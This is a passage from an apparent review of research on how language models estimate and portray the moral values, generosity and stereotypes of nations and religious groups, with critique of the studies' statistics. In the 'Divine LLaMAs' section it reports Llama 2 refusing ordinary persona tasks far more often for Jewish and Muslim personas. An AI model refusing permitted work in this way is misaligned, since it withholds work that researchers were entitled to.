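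Familiar questionnaires pose another difficulty, because their questions and scoring rules are probably in the training data. In *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, Han, Song and colleagues (2025) tested 21 models on four questionnaires, including the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. The models were very good at identifying which trait each question measures. When the researchers asked GPT-5 to answer so as to get a particular score, it missed by 0.1 points on average, whereas random answers would miss by about 2. This doesn't show that models aim for particular scores without being asked. But a model asked to answer as a conservative could reproduce the profile that psychologists have published, and the result would overstate how well it understands conservatives.

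Even a reliable questionnaire score may not predict what a model does in practice. Jung and colleagues compared models' scores on a racism questionnaire with their housing recommendations for Black and white users. The models that seemed least racist on the questionnaire tended to treat the two groups more unequally.

### A sounder design

For the housing test, Jung and colleagues wrote pairs of user profiles that differed only in race. An evaluator could test religion the same way with the dictator game, giving a model the instructions that human players received and changing only the word for the persona's religion. Each prompt should mention only one persona, because naming a second group might make the model emphasise the contrast between them.

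Hallin and colleagues found that religious Americans gave clearly more than atheists only when the players' religions were visible. An accurate model should reproduce this pattern, whereas a model that applies a stereotype of believers as generous would predict a large gap whether or not religion was visible. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) similarly separates group effects that human data support from those that they don't. Because the money in Hallin and colleagues' games was imaginary, the evaluator should also include an experiment with real payments.

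Using names instead of labels makes the comparison harder to interpret. *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* (Wang, Brignac and colleagues, 2025) asked models to invent profiles of people. Given only names meant to suggest white people, GPT-4o-mini made 80% of the profiles Jewish. This probably reflects the particular names more than how the model represents white Americans.

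The evaluator also needs many replies. With 20 replies per group that vary as much as real people's answers do, the standard error of the gap would be about 0.32 standard deviations, far too large to detect a real difference of 0.12. A reliable test would take about 1,100 replies per group, as many as a study of people would need. Repeating one prompt measures the randomness of the model's output, not the variety among people. For a fair comparison of the spreads, the personas should vary in age, sex and income as the human participants did, with the same mix in each religious group.

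When Jeoung and colleagues raised GPT-4's randomness setting, its answers became more varied, but the errors in its averages hardly changed.

Numerical answers can also miss differences in what a model associates with a group. In *Directionality and representativeness are differentiable components of stereotypes in large language models*, Nicolas and Caliskan (2024) asked ChatGPT to list characteristics that American culture associates with various groups. They scored the lists for warmth, which includes moral character and friendliness. Christians and Hindus scored about equally warm, but a much larger share of the characteristics listed for Christians concerned warmth, a difference that ratings alone would have missed.

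These choices give evaluators many chances to find the result they expect, even if they don't mean to, so Khan and colleagues recommend preregistering such tests.

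## How models estimate the moral values of nations and faiths

An evaluator can ask a model what a group values without having it speak as a member. In *Do AI Systems Accurately Estimate Moral Diversity Around the Globe?*, Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues (2026) compared models' estimates of the moral values of 48 nations with answers from 90,802 people. They published the full research in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*.

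### The average person in 48 countries

The participants had filled in the current moral foundations questionnaire. According to *Age, gender, and score distributions of moral foundations*, it has 36 statements, six for each foundation, and people rate from 1 to 5 how well each one describes them. Zewail's team adjusted the answers to match each country's mix of ages and sexes, according to Dolan (2026) in *Scientists tested AI's moral compass*. The team then asked several OpenAI models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, how the average person in each country would rate the same statements.

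The researchers asked every question ten times. One model rating 36 statements ten times for 48 countries gives 17,280 answers, one sixth of the full set of 103,680. The researchers ran similar tests on Meta's LLaMa models and Google's Gemini Pro.

To measure how wrong a model was about a country, they used the Euclidean distance:

$$D = \sqrt{\sum_{f=1}^{6} (m_f - h_f)^2}$$

Here *m* is the model's estimate for a foundation and *h* is the human average. If people in a country average 4 on every foundation, a model that estimates 3.5 throughout is about 1.2 away. A model that estimates 4.5 for three foundations and 3.5 for the other three is also about 1.2 away, although its average across the foundations is correct. Interpreting the distance therefore also requires the direction of each error.

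The models' estimates were furthest from people's actual moral concerns in the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa. The models overestimated the moral concerns of people in Western countries such as the United States, Canada and Australia, and underestimated those of people in countries such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. They tended to overestimate concern for care and authority in the West, and they underestimated concern for equality and purity in most countries, particularly less Western ones. Zewail concludes in UMass Amherst's *Aliah Zewail Co-authors New Research on Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models* (2026) that models portray less Western nations "as less morally concerned than they actually are".

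The researchers compare this to a human habit called valence inaccuracy, in which people overestimate good traits in groups like their own and underestimate them in others. But a model could produce a similar pattern without favouring any group. Suppose people average 3.4 in one country and 4.2 in another, and a model with little information about either estimates 3.8 for both. It will overestimate the first by 0.4 and underestimate the second by 0.4. People outside the West do tend to score higher on purity, at least, according to a review of earlier research in Howard, Su and Fraser's *Cross-Cultural Value Attribution in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026). Some of the error may therefore come from models placing all countries too close together, which *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* found on other scales. Such flattening of national differences would be the opposite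 of the exaggeration that Jeoung and colleagues found between American parties.

The survey answers may also contribute to the error. People in some countries are more likely to agree with any survey statement, which raises their scores on every foundation. A model that didn't allow for this would seem to underestimate their moral concern. This can't be the whole explanation, because the models overestimate some foundations and underestimate others in the same Western countries.

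Zewail and colleagues also checked whether the use of English explained the models' errors. They surveyed another 4,666 people in nine non-English-speaking countries, using translations into languages such as Arabic, Spanish and Urdu, and questioned the models in the same languages. The models still underestimated the moral values of non-Western populations. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) reached a compatible result with a different method. The moral judgements of the model they tested varied with the language of the prompt, but this variation didn't reproduce the real differences between countries.

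In a further test, the researchers replaced moral foundations with Morality-as-Cooperation, a theory that divides morality into seven ways of cooperating, such as helping family, returning favours and being brave. They found the same pattern in data from 63 countries in 29 languages. The result is therefore unlikely to depend on how one questionnaire defines purity or care, though a general tendency to agree with statements could affect both.

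Most of the 90,802 participants answered online, and Dolan notes that they may be better educated and more globally connected than their compatriots. This is a serious weakness in countries where many people are rarely online, but it probably doesn't explain the models' low estimates for purity. If educated city-dwellers care less about purity than other people in their country, a better sample would have given a higher human average, and the models' estimates would have fallen even further below it.

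The cause of the errors is uncertain. Mohammad Atari, one of the researchers, told Dolan that models may be more accurate about countries with greater press freedom, such as the Netherlands and Sweden. Those countries are also rich, Western and well represented online, so press freedom may matter less than the amount of text available. Atari also suspects that the tuning that makes chatbots polite contributes to the errors, since many of the people who rate the answers are Western.

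### Which moral concerns go with religiosity

These errors are about nations, so to judge what they imply about religious people, we need to know what those people value. *Religious moral righteousness over care* (Saroglou and Craninx, 2021) combined 45 studies that correlated religiosity with the moral foundations. The studies used the older questionnaire, which has five foundations because it groups equality and proportionality as fairness.

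| Measure | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religiosity, all countries | 0.09 | −0.02 | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.51 |
| Religiosity, United States | 0.08 | −0.03 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| Religiosity, other Western countries | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.37 |
| Fundamentalism | 0.00 | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| Spirituality | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.37 |

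The correlation with care is about as weak as the one Kelly and colleagues found between religiosity and helping, but the correlation with purity is strong for this field. In the imaginary town where half the people are believers, a randomly chosen believer would outscore a randomly chosen non-believer about 55% of the time on care and 80% on purity.

Saroglou and Craninx conclude that religious morality is more about order, self-restraint and purity than about caring for others. Their correlations support a slightly narrower claim, because they show how religious people differ from less religious people, not which values religious people hold most strongly. A devout person could rate care above purity and still differ from an atheist only on purity, if both rate care equally highly.

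One of the older questionnaire's purity items mentions God, which makes some of the correlation between religiosity and purity automatic. In Saroglou's data, removing that item lowered the correlation from 0.45 to 0.32, still well above the figure for care. The results also depend on what kind of religion researchers measure. Fundamentalism was not correlated with care, whereas spirituality was correlated about equally with care and purity. But only three American studies, with 1,855 participants in total, measured spirituality.

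The same review covers 27 studies of how religious people weigh moral rules against consequences. In some, participants had to decide whether to break a moral rule to help someone, for example by lying to spare a dying acquaintance serious harm. In the United States, more religious people tended to keep to the rule, but in Belgium, religiosity predicted this only when the harm was not severe. Rigid rule-following may therefore be more typical of some religious communities than of religion in general.

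Of the 44 studies that measured general religiosity, 32 were American, 11 came from other Western countries and one was Turkish. Howard and colleagues cite more recent research on Arab citizens of Israel, in which religious Muslims scored higher than non-religious participants on every moral foundation except care. This suggests the pattern isn't confined to Christians, but evidence from outside the West is still limited.

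### Purity and the folk image of the devout

Participants in Dayer and colleagues' experiment pictured a believer as above all kind. A model that reproduced this stereotype would exaggerate how much more believers care about others than nonbelievers do, and might miss how much more they care about purity. The errors that Zewail's team found look similar at first sight, since the models overestimated care and underestimated purity.

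The models overestimated care in Western countries, many of which are fairly secular, and underestimated the moral concerns of Nigerians, Moroccans and Indonesians, who are much more religious than Australians. This pattern doesn't fit the folk belief that faith makes people good, which should have led the models to overestimate the moral concerns of the more religious populations.

People also have a less flattering image of the devout, as prudish and preoccupied with sin. A model relying on that image would overestimate how much people in religious countries value purity, but the models underestimate it, which contradicts both images. A likelier explanation is that the models' estimates stay close to the views of Western, fairly secular writers, who see morality largely as not hurting people.

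This reasoning has a gap because the prompts named countries rather than religions. Nigeria has tens of millions of Christians and tens of millions of Muslims, so an estimate for "the average Nigerian" doesn't show how a model would describe either group. Nearly everyone in Morocco is Muslim, but the country also has its own history, laws and level of wealth. In Hallin and colleagues' games, how people shared money depended on their country as well as their religion, so a model's error about Moroccans could be about their country rather than their religion.

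A direct test would be to have a model estimate the scores of religious and non-religious people in one country. Saroglou and Craninx's figures for the United States imply a gap of roughly 1.3 standard deviations on purity and 0.16 on care, if we again treat the population as two equal halves. A model that relied on the stereotype that believers are kinder would predict a much wider gap on care. The evaluator should use the newer questionnaire for both the human and the model scores. The older one was less reliable and less comparable between cultures, as Musa, Müller and Hopp (2026) point out in *Validation of the moral foundations questionnaire-2 (MFQ-2) in Germany*.

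### Values attributed to people in churches, mosques and temples

Howard and colleagues came closer to testing faiths separately, using six models that process images as well as text. They showed the models pictures of the same person in different settings, such as a Christian church, a mosque, a synagogue, a Hindu temple and a Shinto shrine, and asked them to list the person's moral, ethical and political values. They then used GPT-5.4 to sort the values into moral foundations. Because the person stays the same, differences between the lists should come from the setting.

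The researchers then compared the models with the World Values Survey, a long-running international study, using worldwide averages for each religious denomination. The survey doesn't measure moral foundations directly, so they assigned its questions to foundations and kept only purity, loyalty and authority, whose scores agreed well with the moral foundations questionnaire. For each pair of religious settings, they checked whether the model and the survey agreed on which ranked higher. The six models agreed with the survey 44% to 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so most did little better than chance.

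The result for care is harder to interpret because the survey didn't yield a reliable human figure. Qwen2.5-VL produced care values most often when the person was in a church, and relatively more loyalty and purity values for a Hindu temple or a Shinto shrine. The warmth of the wording differed even more sharply between settings in a newer model, Qwen3.6-27B. Its lists of ethical values scored 0.93 for the church and 0.52 for the Hindu temple on a measure that counts words for friendliness and morality.

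This fits Nicolas and Caliskan's finding that warmth made up a larger share of ChatGPT's description of Christians than of Hindus. These models may apply the stereotype of the kind believer mainly to Christians. But a person in a temple could be a tourist, and a list of words doesn't show how strongly a model estimates that people hold the values it mentions. Another model, Gemma-4-31B, refused to answer more than 90% of the time, which Howard and colleagues consider a reasonable response to a question about one person's values.

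### Public opinion on religion in Asia

*Mind the Gap* (Shankar, S P and colleagues, 2026) used Pew Research Center surveys on religion and social attitudes in 12 countries and territories, including India, Indonesia, Japan, Sri Lanka and Thailand. These surveys were designed to represent whole populations, which avoids the problem of relying on online volunteers.

The researchers gave each multiple-choice question to a model and compared the probability it assigned to every option with the share of people who had chosen that option. This tests whether the model's own spread of answers matches the public's. It isn't an estimate of anyone's opinion, because the basic prompt is the survey question itself, not a question about what Indians or Thais think.

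They used two main measures of the distance between the model's probabilities *p* and the human shares *q*. The Hellinger distance compares their square roots:

$$H = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\sqrt{\sum_i \left(\sqrt{p_i} - \sqrt{q_i}\right)^2}$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each distribution with the average of the two, *a*:

$$JSD = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i p_i \log_2 \frac{p_i}{a_i} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i q_i \log_2 \frac{q_i}{a_i}$$

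Both measures are 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no option in common. In the invented example, 50% of Catholics would send their £50 abroad, 30% would give it nearby and 20% would split it. A model that answers 40%, 40% and 20% has a Hellinger distance of 0.08 and a divergence of 0.009. One that answers 90%, 10% and 0% has a distance of 0.39 and a divergence of 0.18. The divergence grows roughly with the square of the distance, so a few very bad answers affect the average divergence more than the average distance.

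Shankar and colleagues also report a representativeness score, which gives partial credit when a model's answer is close to the public's on an ordered scale. GPT-4o-Mini scored 95.2% on non-religious questions and 90.2% on religious ones, while Gemini-2.5-Flash scored 94.6% and 89.9%. They conclude from results like these that models consistently fail to represent religious views.

The numbers don't fully support that conclusion. The two main distance measures hardly differed for religious questions. GPT-4o-Mini's divergence was 0.004 lower on them and its Hellinger distance 0.008 higher, while Gemini did slightly better on religion by both measures. The higher figures of 95.2% and 94.6% are also the ones reported for questions about government and politics alone. GPT-4o-Mini scored only 88.8% on demographic questions, below its score for religion. So these two models matched opinion on politics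 better than opinion on religion, but religion wasn't uniquely difficult for them. The researchers identified religious questions by searching for the words "religion" and "religious", which would miss a question about God or karma that used neither.

Asking in a local language improved the models' estimates by one measure but hardly at all by the other. The table shows three of the smaller models tested.

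| Model and place | Divergence, English | Divergence, local language | Hellinger, English | Hellinger, local language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, Sri Lanka (Sinhala) | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Llama 3.2, Taiwan (Chinese) | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Mistral 7B, South Korea (Korean) | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.48 |

The divergence is more sensitive to extreme errors, so using the local language may have corrected some of the worst mismatches and left the ordinary ones in place. Llama 3.2 was close to the maximum distance in both languages, but it had only about a billion weights, so its failure is weak evidence about larger models.

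To study minorities, the researchers used IndiBias, a set of tests for stereotypes in India. They had GPT-4o-Mini choose the more plausible of two scenarios about religious groups. Some scenarios were positive and others were negative. The researchers converted its choices into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players, and subtracted each group's rating for positive scenarios from its rating for negative ones. A score above zero therefore means that negative scenarios about the group were rated higher than positive ones. The scores were 28.9 for Shia Muslims, 23.3 for Sunni Muslims, 16.8 for Jains, 16.5 for Parsis, −5.0 for Christians, −9.3 for Sikhs and −13.0 for Hindus.

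Sikhs and Christians are minorities in India too, so the model didn't simply favour the majority. The differences also look modest, since a 28.9-point rating advantage in chess corresponds to an expected score of 54%. The test has no human figures for comparison, so it shows only that the model associates some groups with bad conduct more readily than others, not how it would estimate those groups' values.

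### Newer models

The 48-country result rests mainly on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are old models. The closest thing to a replication on models from 2026 is *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, in which Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 along with Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. They used 101 questions from the World Values Survey instead of the moral foundations, so their results can't show whether newer models still underestimate purity.

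The researchers first asked each model in English, without mentioning a country, and measured how far its answer was from the answers of people in a given country. Then they asked the model, in the survey's language, how someone from that country would answer, and measured the distance again. The scale runs from 0 to 1.

| Model | Distance before | Distance after | Share of distance removed | Questions answered |
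|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.343 | 0.270 | 21% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.366 | 0.291 | 20% | 79% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.317 | 0.283 | 11% | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.312 | 0.293 | 6% | 93% |

As in Khan and colleagues' test, some of the distance was unavoidable because each reply was a single option. Even so, asking for a prediction removed at most about a fifth of the distance. For every model except Claude, asking for a prediction worked better than telling the model to answer as if it came from the country.

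All four models' predictions improved most on religiosity. GPT-5.4 correctly placed Egypt, Jordan and Morocco well above the world average, and China, Canada and Great Britain well below it. This is some evidence that models know something about religion outside the West. But predicting that Moroccans will say God is important in their lives is easier than predicting how they will rate a statement about purity, even though the two are related.

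The predictions also improved more for Arab countries than for Britain, Canada or the United States. This is compatible with what Zewail's team found, though it seems to be the reverse, because Wedgwood and colleagues measured improvement. A model whose ordinary answers already resemble British ones has little room to improve when told that the person is British, so it can improve much less for Britain than for Jordan and still be more accurate about Britain.

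Jais, a model built for Arabic, moved slightly further from the answers of Arab respondents when Wedgwood and colleagues asked it to predict them, whereas all four general models moved closer. But Jais has only 8 billion weights, so its size may have mattered more than its training in Arabic.

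## How models speak as a member of a group

Wedgwood and colleagues tested four general models, and three came closer to a country's survey answers when predicting those answers than when responding as someone from that country. Speaking as a member of a group seems to introduce additional errors. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) traces two of these errors to how developers train models.

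### Two proposed causes

One error is misportrayal, in which a model's portrait of a group resembles what outsiders say about it more than what members say. A Hindu who complains online about a late train has no reason to mention being Hindu, so a model can't connect her way of writing with Hindus. The word "Hindu" appears mostly in text about Hindus, which outsiders may well have written. A persona prompt that names the group therefore makes the model draw on text about the group, including text by outsiders.

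The other error is flattening. During pretraining, a model gives each possible next word a probability, and the training program penalises it more heavily the less probability it gave to the word that really came next. The average penalty, called cross-entropy, is

$$L = -\sum_y q(y)\,\log p(y)$$

where *q*(*y*) is how often *y* occurs in the text and *p*(*y*) is the model's probability for it. Wang and colleagues argue that this rewards the likelier answer and discourages a range of answers, so differences within a group disappear.

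The formula doesn't quite support them, because the penalty is smallest when *p* equals *q*. If 60% of the Catholics in the training text would send their £50 abroad and 40% would give it nearby, a model minimizes its penalty by answering in the same proportions. A model that gave "nearby" zero probability would incur an infinite penalty.

Preference tuning seems a more likely cause, since it pushes a model towards answers that raters like. Wang and colleagues suspect that it narrowed the GPT models' answers. A model may also have seen too little text by young or lapsed Catholics to produce distinct answers for them. All four models in the experiment had received further training after pretraining, so the results can't show which stage caused the flattening. Knowing the stage would help anyone trying to fix the problem, because a developer can change the tuning much more easily than the text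 on the web.

### Members, imitators and models

Wang and colleagues recruited 3,200 people in the United States for a study of 16 identities covering race, gender, combinations of the two, age and disability. Some participants answered questions as themselves, while others answered as they imagined a member of another group would; for example, a white person might imitate a Black person. The researchers then told GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Wizard Vicuna Uncensored to speak from the perspective of each identity, and collected 100 answers to each question.

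The researchers compared the answers using a program that converts text into numbers, giving similar numbers to texts with similar meanings. For each of a model's answers, they found the closest answer by a real member and the closest by an imitator. If the imitators' answers were closer on average, the researchers counted the model as misportraying the group. They repeated the comparison with five other measures, some of which used shared words or ratings on a five-point scale.

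The table shows how often a model's responses were significantly closer to the imitators' answers. Six measures and four models gave 24 comparisons for the question about what life is like for the group, and 48 for two questions about politics.

| Persona | Life as a member | Political opinions |
|---|---|---|
| White person | 23 of 24 | 15 of 48 |
| Person with impaired vision | 18 of 24 | 27 of 48 |
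| Non-binary person | 16 of 24 | 32 of 48 |

The six measures all score the same answers, so 23 out of 24 is weaker evidence than 23 separate experiments would be. Misportrayal also depended on the task. There was hardly any when participants and models judged whether a message was toxic, because identity made little difference to anyone's answer.

Wang and colleagues suggest that misportrayal is worst for groups that outsiders mention more often than members do. White Americans, for example, rarely remark on being white. In one answer about immigration, GPT-4 spoke as a person with impaired vision and said it couldn't fully see the pictures of crowds at the border, which is how a sighted person might imagine blindness affecting someone's politics.

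Flattening was more uniform, with all four models giving less varied answers than real members did on every question, by nearly every measure. In 100 answers, the GPT models tended to use only three of the five points on the rating scale. When speaking as non-binary people, the models often described the difficulty of having one's pronouns ignored, as if everyone in the group used "they", though one real participant used both "he" and "they".

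The researchers also tried two partial remedies. Replacing "a Black man" with a name such as Darnell Pierre often brought the answers closer to those of Black participants. This did not work when Llama 2 played Black men, and names helped less with white personas. Raising the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is, made GPT-4 incoherent before its answers became as varied in meaning as people's.

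Names would probably work less well for indicating religion. "Muhammad" suggests an ethnic background as well as a faith, hardly any names suggest atheism, and no name shows whether a person is devout or lapsed.

Some users want a wide range of reactions but don't need them to represent anyone. Wang and colleagues found that personas without sensitive labels, such as invented individuals with pets and favourite meals, produced at least as wide a range as personas with them. A charity looking for possible objections to its letter could therefore leave religion out of its prompts.

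Religion was not among the 16 identities, and the researchers ran the models in July and August 2023, so applying the findings to religious groups is partly guesswork. Believers name their own religion in testimonies, sermons and arguments, which might protect them from misportrayal. But people who write about their faith are probably more committed than those who don't, and a model could learn to make every Catholic sound like a teacher of the faith. Muslims may be at more risk of misportrayal because non-Muslims write a great deal of the English text about them.

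Comparing members with imitators would also miss any stereotype that both share. Ward and King found that religious people see themselves as highly moral, and an outsider imitating a devout person might well describe the same character. A model that produced a highly moral believer would then be equally close to both groups, so the test would not reveal the stereotype. Researchers have to compare personas with how members behave to detect it.

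### Personas with a religion

In *Divine LLaMAs*, Plaza-del-Arco, Cercas Curry and colleagues (2024) gave seven models 19 personas: devout, practising and "cultural" Jews, Catholics, Protestants, Muslims, Buddhists and Hindus, plus one non-religious person. The models had to name the main emotion each persona would feel in each of 7,586 events that real people had reported, such as a betrayal by friends. Repeating this with three wordings of the persona prompt produced about three million answers.

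Llama 2 13B refused 56% of the time when it had to answer as a Jew and 32% of the time as a Muslim. The reported rates were below 9% for Christians and Hindus and close to zero for the non-religious persona. These refusals had largely disappeared by the next generation. Llama 3 8B refused 7% to 8% of the time for Jews and Muslims, Llama 3 70B almost never did, and GPT-4o never did.

The emotions that models attributed to religious groups were often caricatures. Every model tended to attribute compassion to Buddhists, regardless of how observant they were. For Hindus, the Llama 2 models often answered *ahimsa* and *dharma*, which are principles of non-violence and right conduct, not emotions. The Llama 3 models answered *krodha*, or wrath. Two generations of models from the same company portrayed Hindus in nearly opposite ways, so at least one probably misrepresents how Hindus feel. Llama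 3 8B also often attributed *kvetch*, a Yiddish word for complaining, to Jews. GPT-4o's answers differed little between religions, except for Buddhists.

The models generally made the non-religious persona frustrated, disappointed and regretful. This is thin evidence for the popular image of the kind believer and the cold atheist. Six of the seven emotions that the original survey asked about were unpleasant, so frustration is a natural response to many of the events. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues did not compare the answers with the feelings of real believers and non-believers. They also set the temperature to zero, which makes a model give its most likely word every time. A persona only slightly more likely to feel compassion than sadness at an event would always answer "compassion", so the method removes variation from the answers. A persona that feels compassion also may not act generously.

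More recent evidence comes from stories. Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026), in *StereoTales*, had 23 models write about 650,000 short stories in ten languages. Each prompt fixed one trait of the main character, such as being Christian, and other models then extracted the rest of the character's profile. The researchers measured how strongly trait *a* goes with trait *b* by

$$\text{lift} = \frac{P(b \mid a)}{P(b)}$$

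which resembles the ratio *R* that Bordalo and colleagues use, except that the comparison group is all characters. They kept statistically significant pairs with a lift of at least 2. As with *R*, a trait can pass this test and still be rare. The link between Jews and finance turned up in 12 of the 23 models.

The researchers asked 247 people in the UK which pairs reinforced harmful stereotypes. They had expected models to write fewer harmful associations about the majority group in each language's main setting, and more about its protected minorities. Christians were an exception, because the models attached more harmful traits to them in the seven languages where the researchers had classed them as the majority group, including English and Italian, than in Arabic, Chinese and Hindi.

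Le Jeune and colleagues suspect that the label leads models to generate a different kind of person in each language. In English, they suggest, "Christian" can lead a model to generate a working-class immigrant from Latin America and then apply stereotypes about such immigrants. Their method counts pairs of traits, so it can't confirm this explanation. If they are right, a researcher who compares Christian and atheist personas without fixing their class and nationality may be measuring attitudes to class and nationality.

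The traits in these stories were attributes such as jobs, income and education, so the results don't show whether models portray Christians as kinder. Like preference tuning, the harm ratings are better suited to insulting stereotypes than to flattering ones. Telling the models to avoid stereotypes reduced the harmful associations, but asking for diverse and inclusive characters did not.

### How well personas predict real believers

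A persona that avoids obvious caricature can still fail to answer as a real person would. In *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026) described individual American respondents from the World Values Survey to a model, using up to eight facts about each, including age, income, ethnicity and religion. The model then answered 31 of the survey's questions as that person. The researchers compared how often it chose the same option as the real person with and without the description in the prompt.

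The descriptions hardly helped. Llama 2 13B matched 37.0% of answers without them and 36.6% with them, while the smaller but newer Qwen3 4B rose from 39.1% to 39.8%. Random guessing would match 27.3%. The table gives Llama's results for five religious categories.

| Category | People (approximate) | Without persona | With persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atheist | 1,070 | 36.3% | 36.7% |
| Catholic | 530 | 38.0% | 37.2% |
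| Protestant | 450 | 38.3% | 36.9% |
| Muslim | 16 | 36.3% | 35.6% |
| Hindu | 14 | 41.4% | 39.6% |

The scores for Muslims and Hindus are very uncertain because the comparison between them relies on only 30 people. The 4-point gap between the Hindu and Muslim personas would have a standard error of about 3.2 points even if every answer were independent. Answers from the same person are related, so the true uncertainty is larger, and the table does not prove that the model understands Hindus better than Muslims.

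The "atheist" category is also suspiciously large, with nearly half of the people whose religion the table records. A far smaller share of Americans call themselves atheists. The category probably includes everyone who belongs to no denomination, many of whom believe in God. Galen complained about similar mixing in studies of people.

A persona can be inaccurate without relying on a stereotype, because religion, age and income predict most opinions only weakly, and even an ideal model would often be wrong about an individual. But Llama became less accurate for Catholics and Protestants when it was given more information about the person, which would not happen with an ideal model. Taday Morocho and colleagues recommend that anyone who uses personas also report the results without them. Both of the models they tested are small, and larger ones may make better use of the descriptions.

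### Muslims and violence

The best-known religious stereotype in language models is the insulting claim that Muslims are violent. *Persistent Anti-Muslim Bias in Large Language Models* (Abid, Farooqi and Zou, 2021) found that GPT-3 often wrote about violence when a prompt contained the word "Muslim". *MIRAGE* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026) reports that GPT-3 gave violent endings to about 66% of prompts that began "Two Muslims walked into a" and compared Muslims to terrorists in 23% of analogy test cases. No other religious group in the research had rates nearly as high. GPT-3 had not gone through preference tuning, so the association must have come from its pretraining text.

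*MIRAGE* was designed to test whether the association survives in the ways people use models now. It has 1,200 basic prompts, each in a Muslim, Christian, Jewish, Hindu and secular version that differ only in the words that identify the person. In some prompts, the model has to continue a text, as in the work of Abid and colleagues, and in others it has to reason step by step first. In a third kind, it acts as an assistant that screens job applicants, recommends loans, moderates posts or summarises refugees' claims. The researchers wrote the evidence in these cases so that a fair assistant could decide either way. They also planned to add news reports to 200 of the prompts, some about recent conflicts, to see whether this strengthens the association.

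*MIRAGE* reports large effects for six models, but Mohammad and Sheikh state that the numbers are placeholders for results still to come, and their conference slides label the charts as illustrative. The paper is therefore a plan for an experiment and provides no evidence yet on whether current models link Muslims with violence more or less than GPT-3 did.

The plan also has a statistical flaw. Its main measure of unequal decisions is

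$$\Delta = 100 \times \text{average of } |s_{\text{Muslim}} - s_{\text{other}}|$$

where *s* is the decision on a scale from 0 to 1. Because the formula ignores which side did better, random variation counts as bias. Imagine a model that approves half of all loans by the toss of a coin, whatever the applicant's religion. In pairs of single decisions, it would score 50 points, and if each *s* were the average of five tosses, it would still score about 25. The researchers also plan to report the difference with its sign. That version would average out at zero for the coin-tossing model, so it is the one to trust.

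Most of these prompts describe a Muslim rather than asking the model to speak as one. They are still relevant to personas, because a model draws on the same training for both. In a "devout Muslim" persona, people associate "devout" with kindness, but GPT-3 associated "Muslim" with violence. A test that averaged results across all believers could miss a model that made devout Christians kinder and devout Muslims harsher.

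### Whether personas act as they say they would

Asking a model how generous atheists are takes much less computation than having it play hundreds of atheists in a game. This shortcut works only if the personas behave as the model predicts. *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (Mannekote, Davies and colleagues, 2025) tested this with the trust game. One player receives $10 and decides how much to send to a second player. The second player receives triple that amount and chooses how much to return. The amount sent is the measure of trust.

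The researchers first asked three models how traits such as age, education and political views affect trust. Each model then took the role of the first player as 50 different personas. The researchers compared the models' predictions with how they played using a rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings are the same and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

The median across nine traits ranged from 0.00 to 0.83, depending on the model and the wording of the question. When predicting dollar amounts, all but the smallest model usually got the order about right or did better than with other wordings, but the models greatly overstated how much the traits mattered. For openness to new experience, the share of variation they predicted differed by 54 to 56 percentage points from the share in their own games. The stereotype a model states can therefore be much stronger than the one it acts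 on.

The researchers also put beliefs about the groups into the prompt, using the model's own predictions in one version and altered beliefs in others. The table shows how closely the personas' behaviour followed these beliefs.

| Beliefs in the prompt | Gemma 2 27B | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| The model's own | 0.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Slightly altered | 0.08 | 0.30 | −0.14 |
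| Heavily altered | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

The two Llama models followed their own beliefs more closely when the prompt included them, but no model followed altered beliefs well. If this holds for religion, a user can't correct a stereotype just by telling the model that believers and atheists are about equally generous.

These correlations are rough because most traits had between two and six categories. With only two, such as citizen and non-citizen, the correlation can only be 1 or −1. There were also only fifty personas, so each category contained few of them. Mannekote and colleagues think newer models that reason at length before answering might be more consistent.

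The personas included religion as a trait, but the published results leave it out. A sample prompt ranks people with no religion as the least trusting, below Muslims, Jews and Christians, but this isn't a finding, because the researchers describe the prompt's rankings as illustrations. The ranking also concerns how much non-religious people trust others, whereas the popular stereotype is that atheists can't be trusted.

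### The missing comparison of believers and atheists

No study seems to have directly tested whether models portray believers as more generous or self-sacrificing than atheists, whether in an economic game, a moral dilemma or the "serial helper" version of the conjunction task. The closest studies leave out religion, but they show what could go wrong in such a test.

*Benevolent Dictators?* (Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models in the dictator game without personas. Most tended to split the money equally, whereas people give away about 28% on average. If a model's religious and atheist personas both split the money equally, the model would show no stereotype but would misrepresent both groups. Small changes in wording also affected the results. Gemini 2.0 Flash was far more generous when the currency was called "BTC" than when it was called "Bitcoin". A gap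 between a "Christian" and an "atheist" prompt could also be an accident of wording, so researchers would need to try many wordings of each.

*LLMs Model Non-WEIRD Populations* (2025) tests cultural personas with the dictator game. (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic.) The prompt describes a tribe and instructs the model to answer as a "representative member". This calls for a typical answer, so the experiment's design flattens differences among the tribe's members.

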